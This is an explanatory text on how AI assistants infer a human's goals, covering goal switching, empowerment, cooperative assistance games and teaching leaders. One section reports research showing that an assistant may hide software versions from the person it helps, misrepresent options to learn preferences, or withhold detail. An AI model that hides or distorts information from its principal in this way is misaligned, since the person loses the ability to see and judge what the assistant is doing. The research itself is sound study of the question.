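AssistanceZero has a milder form of the problem. Its network can represent any arrangement of blocks, but it learned which arrangements are likely from a collection of houses, and the test houses came from the same collection. Helping a leader build something else, such as a bridge, would be a harder test.

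### When the goal changes

If the assistant assumes that the goal is fixed, evidence accumulates without limit. Suppose room A is to the left, room B is to the right, and the leader steps the right way two times in three. After 20 more steps left than right, the odds on room A are about a million to one. If the leader then switches to room B, the assistant must see 20 more steps right than left before the odds are even again.

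The remedy is to add a switching step to the update. Before looking at the leader's next action, the assistant moves a little of each goal's probability to the other goals:

new belief in g = (1 − c) × old belief in g + c × (1 − old belief in g) / (number of goals − 1)

Here c is the chance that the goal has changed since the last step, and the formula assumes that every other goal is equally likely to replace it. The assistant then applies Bayes' rule as before. With two goals and a 2 per cent chance of a switch, a belief of 0.99 becomes 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 0.97, before any new evidence arrives. If the leader's actions give no evidence about the goal, the belief drifts towards 0.5 and reaches about 0.83 after ten steps in total.

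With the switching step, even an endless run of steps to the left never takes the belief in A above 98 per cent. This makes it much quicker to reverse. When the leader turns round, the belief in A falls like this:

| Steps to the right | Belief in A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 35% |

An assistant that allows for changes of goal can never be certain what the leader's goal is. If the goal never changes, the assistant is less sure than it should be, and if it waits for 99 per cent certainty before helping, it will never help. A larger c lets the assistant notice a change sooner but also makes it more easily misled by a stray step.

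This step handles a leader who swaps one listed goal for another, as in ColorGrid, but not one who adds "no dairy" to a cake already under discussion. That goal was never on the list, and it narrows the earlier one instead of replacing it. Ma and colleagues deal with such changes by editing the set of goals after each round, but their method has no counterpart to c, so how readily the assistant gives up an old goal depends on the language model.

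### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant could also try to keep as many options open for the leader as possible, without inferring the leader's goal. Researchers measure this with empowerment, which is how much the leader's actions can influence future states. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the leader could bring about within a given time. Eight possible outcomes give 3 bits, and four give 2.

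In the original corridor, where opening one door locks the other, an assistant that maximizes empowerment would leave the latch alone, because the leader can then still open either door by hand. It would do this even if the leader had announced room A as the goal.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in 2020, in the simulation where an assistant moves heavy blocks out of a person's way. In these runs, the person started in the centre of a grid with a block on each side:

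| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 1.91 |
| Inference, two possible goals including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inference, two possible goals, true one missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inference, every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Empowerment never failed, but it took more steps than inference, even when inference used a bad list of possible goals. The step counts for inference are low partly because they leave out runs in which the person never reached the goal. When the person started in a corner, where two blocks were enough to trap them, inference with every square as a possible goal succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

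Du and colleagues also tested a simpler measure on 20 people playing Lunar Lander. A computer copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. During training, one version received a small bonus for being in states from which random actions led to widely varying positions. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this version and 17 per cent with one trained without the bonus. The bonus taught the copilot to keep the craft slow and stable, which is useful wherever the player wants to land. If the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

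*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the successor to this work, made the approach practical in larger settings, including the cooking game Overcooked. It uses "effective empowerment", which measures the influence people have through the actions they actually take, rather than the most influence they could have. A neural network estimates it by learning which future states tend to follow which actions.

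The same work proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment puts a lower bound on the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational person. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over those states. The second assumption is strong, because most people care about only a few features of the world.

### What empowerment leaves out

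*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly empowerment can go wrong when most of the world is irrelevant to the leader. In its example, the leader has four possible goals and three time steps. The assistant can set the leader's controls to operate either a board of seven switches that serve no purpose or the moves that achieve the goals.

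With the board, the leader can flip any switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, the leader can achieve any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the board, and the leader can't achieve anything they want.

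Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to goal inference through "goal revelation", the amount an observer learns about the leader's goal by watching what happens. They prove that the following quantities can only stay the same or increase from left to right:

minimum set by how often the leader succeeds ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence the leader actually uses ≤ empowerment

The minimum exists because an observer can guess the goal from what the leader achieves. If two goals are equally likely and the leader achieves its goal 90 per cent of the time, whichever it is, an observer must learn at least 0.53 bits about the goal. In the example, the useful controls reveal the 2 bits needed to distinguish four goals, while the board reveals nothing.

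A goal can be easy to infer even when the leader cannot achieve it. An interface could swap two goals, so that a leader who tries for one always gets the other's result. An observer who knows about the swap would learn just as much as before, but the leader's success rate would fall from 90 per cent to zero. An assistant that aimed only to make goals easy to infer would have no reason to undo the swap. Effective empowerment should avoid the switchboard, since a leader pursuing a real goal has no use for it, but it would not detect the swap either.

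The researchers also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments that had no useless switches and no swaps, using each measure to pick the best of 50 states. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed 58 per cent of the time, and goal revelation and the minimum set by success 42 per cent, so the measures often disagree even in favourable conditions. Only the leader's success across a set of candidate goals guarantees something about the other measures, and someone has to supply those goals before it can be calculated. Empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, but without one it can't be used to identify which options are worth keeping.

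Empowering one person can also harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, leaving colleagues fewer options. They trained assistants in grids with movable boxes, a user to help and a bystander. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions.

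The figure changed greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues also prove that a bystander loses out overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough and gains elsewhere don't make up for it. This is nearly true by definition, so the simulations are more informative. An assistant that infers goals could cause the same harm, because the reward in an HGMDP covers only the leader's interests unless the designer adds other people's.

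### When to infer and when to keep options open

The block-moving results give a rough estimate of how complete the assistant's list of goals has to be for inference to beat empowerment. Suppose the list has two goals and includes the true one with probability q. If the true goal is on the list, inference takes 2.57 steps. If it isn't, the person reaches the goal 55 per cent of the time, in 3.3 steps, and otherwise gets stuck. Empowerment takes 4.8 steps either way. If getting stuck is as bad as 20 wasted steps, inference is better when q is above about 73 per cent. If it is as bad as 1,000 wasted steps, the point at which Du and colleagues stopped a run, q has to be above 99.5 per cent.

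Inference should therefore do better when the list of goals is short and reliable, or when someone can quickly undo a mistake. Folders on a computer meet both conditions. A learned predictor like AssistanceZero's extends inference to very large goal sets if the goals have a common structure, the reward splits into small parts, and there are enough examples to learn from. Language models are more useful when goals are easy to put into words and the leader is willing to talk, since the leader can then mention goals that nobody listed.

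Empowerment is the better choice when the goals are unknown, mistakes could trap the leader, and most of what the leader can influence matters to them. Examples include clearing obstacles and steadying a spacecraft. Empowerment is a poor choice when the leader's controls affect many things they don't care about, or when several people compete for the same space.

Du and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, and point out that their stuck runs would have recovered if the assistant had switched to empowerment, because it would then have moved the block off the goal. A designer could combine them through a catch-all goal, by making the reward under "something else" depend on how many useful options the leader still has. An assistant that was 80 per cent sure of "something else" would then mostly avoid removing the leader's options, and one that was 95 per cent sure of room A would mostly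 help with room A. The designer would still have to decide which options count as useful, and how much each is worth compared with a step saved on the way to room A.

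## Leaders who adapt to the assistant

In an HGMDP, the leader's policy is fixed before the assistant starts planning. The assistant can use the leader's habits in its planning, but the leader never considers what the assistant believes. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that their leader is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant".

Such a leader can still react to what the assistant does, because the results, such as a locked door, are part of the visible state. But the model leaves out leaders who act to change the assistant's belief. Suppose the leader wants room B but has to walk left first to read the noticeboard. A leader who knew the assistant was watching might point at door B before setting off, and stop pointing once the assistant had understood. The policy π(a | s, g) can include pointing, but the probability of pointing has to be the same whether the assistant's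 belief in room B is 6 per cent or 99 per cent.

### A game with two policies

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a model, which later papers call an assistance game, in which the leader's policy is also open to choice. The players share a reward that depends on a fixed parameter θ, which only the leader sees. The game has nearly the same components as an HGMDP, with θ in place of the goal, but it leaves out π, the leader's fixed policy. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

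Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the HGMDP as a special case of their own model. The main difference they see is that the HGMDP treats the human as part of the environment. To show why this matters, they give an example in which a leader and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The leader first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

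A leader with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a leader who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this learns from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this leader. If the leader makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The leader gives up 0.02 on the items it makes itself and gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

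Making one of each always brings 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples brings 92(1 − θ). The leader should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). The robot's best responses stay the same if it expects this, so neither player has a reason to change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if those demonstrations earn less reward. They also simulated a leader steering a robot around a grid before the robot had to act alone. An efficient leader went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one visited both good spots. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the instructive demonstrations.

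Choosing two policies at once is much harder than choosing one in general cooperative games with hidden information. Here the leader's only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can turn the game into a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator. Like an HGMDP, this POMDP has one hidden state for each pair of a visible state and a value of θ. The drawback is its number of actions, because on each turn the coordinator gives the leader a rule with an action for every possible goal. If the possible goals are two rooms and the leader has two possible steps, there are four rules, but with 226 folders and two possible clicks there are 2²²⁶.

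*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced an exact method that needs exponentially less computation. It is still too slow for a robot to use while working with someone, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac.

### Fixing the leader's policy again

Suppose the leader in an assistance game always follows the same policy, which depends only on the state and θ. With a finite set of values for θ, the game becomes an HGMDP in three steps:

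1. The possible values of θ become the goals, and the leader's fixed policy becomes π.
2. In the game both players move at once, whereas in an HGMDP they take turns. The assistant therefore moves first, and the state stores its action without changing anything else. The leader's policy ignores the stored action.
3. When the leader replies, both actions take effect together, with the transition probabilities and reward that the game assigns to that pair.

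When the leader's policy is fixed, only the assistant's policy is left to choose, and finding the best response means solving a single-agent POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained their Minecraft assistant against a fixed model of the leader, credit this general result to Shah and colleagues (2020).

The conversion even works for a leader who teaches, provided the teaching follows a fixed rule. If the leader points at door B whenever the belief in B, calculated in some agreed way, is below 50 per cent, a designer can add the calculated belief to the visible state. But an HGMDP can't be used to work out how the leader should teach, or how the teaching would change if the assistant began to interpret it differently.

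### A ceiling on inference

If a leader doesn't teach, the assistant can watch and still be unsure of the goal, no matter how competent the leader is. Lazarski and Fisac demonstrate this with a leader and a robot who build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The leader places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

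Suppose the leader never makes a mistake but ignores what the robot might infer. A leader who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can begin with either block, so places one at the side half the time. If the robot's starting belief in the wide shape is b and it sees a block go to the side, Bayes' rule gives

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

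| Starting belief in the wide shape | After a block at the side | Robot's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | Top |
| 30% | 46% | Top |
| 33.3% | 50% | Either |
| 50% | 67% | Side |
| 90% | 95% | Side |

At a starting belief of 0.3, the result is 0.6/1.3, or 0.46. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. A leader who wants the wide shape can't prevent this by starting on top instead, because the robot would then be certain of the tall shape and complete it with the side block.

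A more rational leader wouldn't help, since this one already makes no mistakes. If an action is one of k best actions for the true goal and one of m for the other goal, seeing it once multiplies the odds on the true goal by at most m/k, which is 2 here. When k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from it.

The ceiling applies to one observation. If the leader could place another side block before the robot moved, that block would rule out the tall shape. The example is hard because the robot must act after one ambiguous move and can neither wait nor ask.

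### A leader who anticipates the inference

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the leader is trying to be understood. It works out what each action means by imagining two leaders and a simpler robot:

1. The first imagined leader works alone and ignores the robot, as in the calculation above.
2. The simpler robot assumes it is watching that leader. It updates its belief to 2b/(1 + b) after a side block, and usually but not always chooses the better response.
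3. The second imagined leader predicts how the simpler robot will respond, and picks the action with the best joint result.
4. The real robot assumes it is watching this second leader. It applies Bayes' rule with that leader's policy and then acts on the result.

With a starting belief of 0.3 and β = 1 for the simpler robot, it answers a side block with another side block 46 per cent of the time. After a block on top, it correctly adds a side block 88 per cent of the time. The second leader's expected rewards are then:

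| Leader's block | Leader wants wide | Leader wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A leader who wants the wide shape should choose the side, and one who wants the tall shape should choose the top. The real robot can therefore treat a side block as a signal for the wide shape. It adds the second side block, and the leader gets the right shape even though the robot was initially uncertain which one the leader wanted.

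This result depends on the simpler robot's occasional errors. If the robot always made its best move, it would complete the tall shape whatever the leader did. Both of the leader's options would then be equally good under either goal, so the leader's choice would reveal nothing about the goal.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies under two conditions. First, the second leader's best actions for each goal must not overlap with those for any other goal. This requires at least as many leader actions as goals, so the result doesn't cover a person who clicks through a few subfolders at a time to reach one of 226 destinations. Second, the two players must do as well when the leader signals the goal as they would if the robot already knew it. The office supplies example doesn't meet this condition, because the leader with θ = 0.49 gives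 up 0.02 of reward by signalling. When both conditions hold, a program can find the policies about as quickly as it could plan with a known goal.

The experiment computed the robot's belief in the block task for many starting beliefs and levels of leader rationality. As the leader became more rational, the ordinary robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the new robot's belief approached certainty. No people took part, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't test whether real leaders behave like the second imagined leader.

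How rational the leader has to be depends heavily on the starting belief. By Lazarski and Fisac's formulas, a side block raises the new robot's belief from 30 per cent to 49 per cent for a leader with β = 1, 66 per cent for β = 2 and 93 per cent for β = 5. From a starting belief of 1 per cent, β has to be about 270 for the belief to reach 50 per cent. The simpler robot then nearly always assumes the tall shape, so a leader who wants the tall shape loses only 0.017 by placing the ambiguous side block, which few people would notice. A leader must be almost perfectly rational to be able to correct the new robot from every starting belief.

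*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) uses the same kind of reasoning over several turns in an earlier cooking example. The leader wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. The leader waits instead of adding spinach, and the robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added it. With β = 5, the pair made the right recipe 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the robot assumed the leader was ignoring it. With β = 1, both methods did poorly.

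### When people do not teach

A robot that looks for signals can find them where nobody sent any. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal robot, which assumes that the leader is just doing the task, with a pragmatic one, which assumes that the leader is teaching. They prove a ranking of the four possible pairings that holds in every game with a shared reward. For the block task with a starting belief of 0.3 and players who make no mistakes, the average rewards are:

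| Pairing, from best to worst | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, teaching leader | 2.0 |
| Literal robot, teaching leader | 1.4 |
| Literal robot, literal leader | 1.4 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal leader | 1.3 |

The proof compares each neighbouring pair in turn. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching leader, so it does at least as well with one as the literal robot does. A teaching leader adapts to the literal robot, so they do at least as well together as a literal leader and the literal robot. The literal robot is the best response to a literal leader, so it does at least as well with one as the pragmatic robot does. Treating a literal leader as a teacher is therefore never better than treating a teacher as a literal leader.

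Which robot to build depends on how many leaders teach, so the ranking alone is not enough to choose. In the block task, the pragmatic robot does 0.1 worse than the other robot with a literal leader and 0.6 better with a teaching one, so it is the better choice if more than one leader in seven teaches. If the starting belief is 0.1, more than seven in nine must teach. If the starting belief is above one third, the two robots make the same moves.

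Evidence from people is less favourable to the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people crossing grids in which three colours of tile could each be safe or dangerous. Some people just did the task, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's success. The robots then inferred which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were teaching, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, though not by a statistically significant margin.

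One reason is that people differ. The teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help, and Milli and Dragan show that such a model can even make inferences about the goal worse.

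Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the leader does, even if its model of the leader is wrong, which gives the leader more control over the outcome. This is true in the block task, where a leader who discovers that a side block means "wide" can get either shape with a pragmatic robot, whereas a literal robot with a starting belief of 0.3 always builds the tall one.

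The reply also changes the standard of comparison. Milli and Dragan measure how well a robot understands people as they already behave, while Lazarski and Fisac consider what a leader could achieve after learning how the robot responds. Lazarski and Fisac's standard makes more sense for a robot that someone uses every day, and Milli and Dragan's for one that has to learn from a single demonstration. Neither paper tests whether people learn to steer a pragmatic robot with practice.

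### When the assistant has reason to hide something

So far, the leader's goal has been the only thing hidden from either player. If each sees only part of the world, the assistant may also have something to tell the leader. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an assistant with the same objective as the leader can then have reason to interfere with what the leader sees. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward, but given the leader more information.

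In one example, the leader wants to install a version of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, and asks for a list of available versions. Only some are compatible with the machine's other software, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can only remove versions from the list before the leader picks one; it can't send a message. Picking a compatible version earns a reward of 1.

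Suppose four versions are available and only one is compatible. If the leader sees the full list, they have a one in four chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, the leader is certain to choose correctly, even without suspecting that any are hidden. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves hiding versions.

Whether this loses information depends on what the leader knows. A leader who doesn't know why versions are missing learns less about what is available, but one who knows the assistant's rule can tell from the shorter list which versions work, which the full list would not have shown. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge the assistant's whole policy by what a leader who knows it can learn, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference.

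If the leader plays optimally, the assistant also has no need to interfere when it can send messages freely or when it knows nothing that the leader doesn't. Less sophisticated leaders can give it two other reasons to interfere. If the leader always picks the best option shown and never uses a choice to send a message, the assistant might misrepresent the available options to find out what the leader prefers. It might also withhold detail that would cause a Boltzmann-rational leader to make more mistakes.

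For example, one of two command settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A leader with β = 1 who sees the exact values earns 3.86 on average, because they often choose wrongly between 0 and 1. If the leader sees only a summary of which setting is better, they treat the better setting as worth its average of 4 and earn 3.93 on average. This result depends on the Boltzmann formula, and a person told which setting was better might choose it every time.

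### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The solutions above assume that the two players already have matching policies. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first efficient learning methods with a proven limit on regret for assistance games. Their game has T rounds. In each, the leader sees a preference, which may be new, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

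They compare the players with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, but require only a fraction of that pair's reward:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned)

The fraction 1 − 1/e is about 63 per cent, so if the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless RP equals NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The difficulty is the number of joint policies, which is already about 30 billion with ten preferences and five actions for each player.

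Regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, the best possible rate, if the players agree on a code in advance, and roughly as T^(3/4) if they have no prior arrangement. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret per round over 10,000 rounds is 0.01 with a code and 0.1 without one. Reaching 0.01 without a code would take 100 million rounds.

In both methods, the leader computes a plan for the two players from the preferences so far, follows the leader's half, and rarely changes it. The assistant learns by trial and error which response works best after each leader action, and adjusts when the leader's plan changes. With a code, the leader can instead spell out the assistant's new policy through a series of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it.

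These guarantees depend on assumptions that an HGMDP doesn't make. The assistant sees the reward after every round. The sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the theorem doesn't cover a leader whose tastes change in response to the assistant. The leader also has to run the prescribed algorithm, which is a lot to ask of a person. Each round is a single exchange, whereas the leader in an HGMDP pursues one goal through a whole episode. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a fixed preference to future work.
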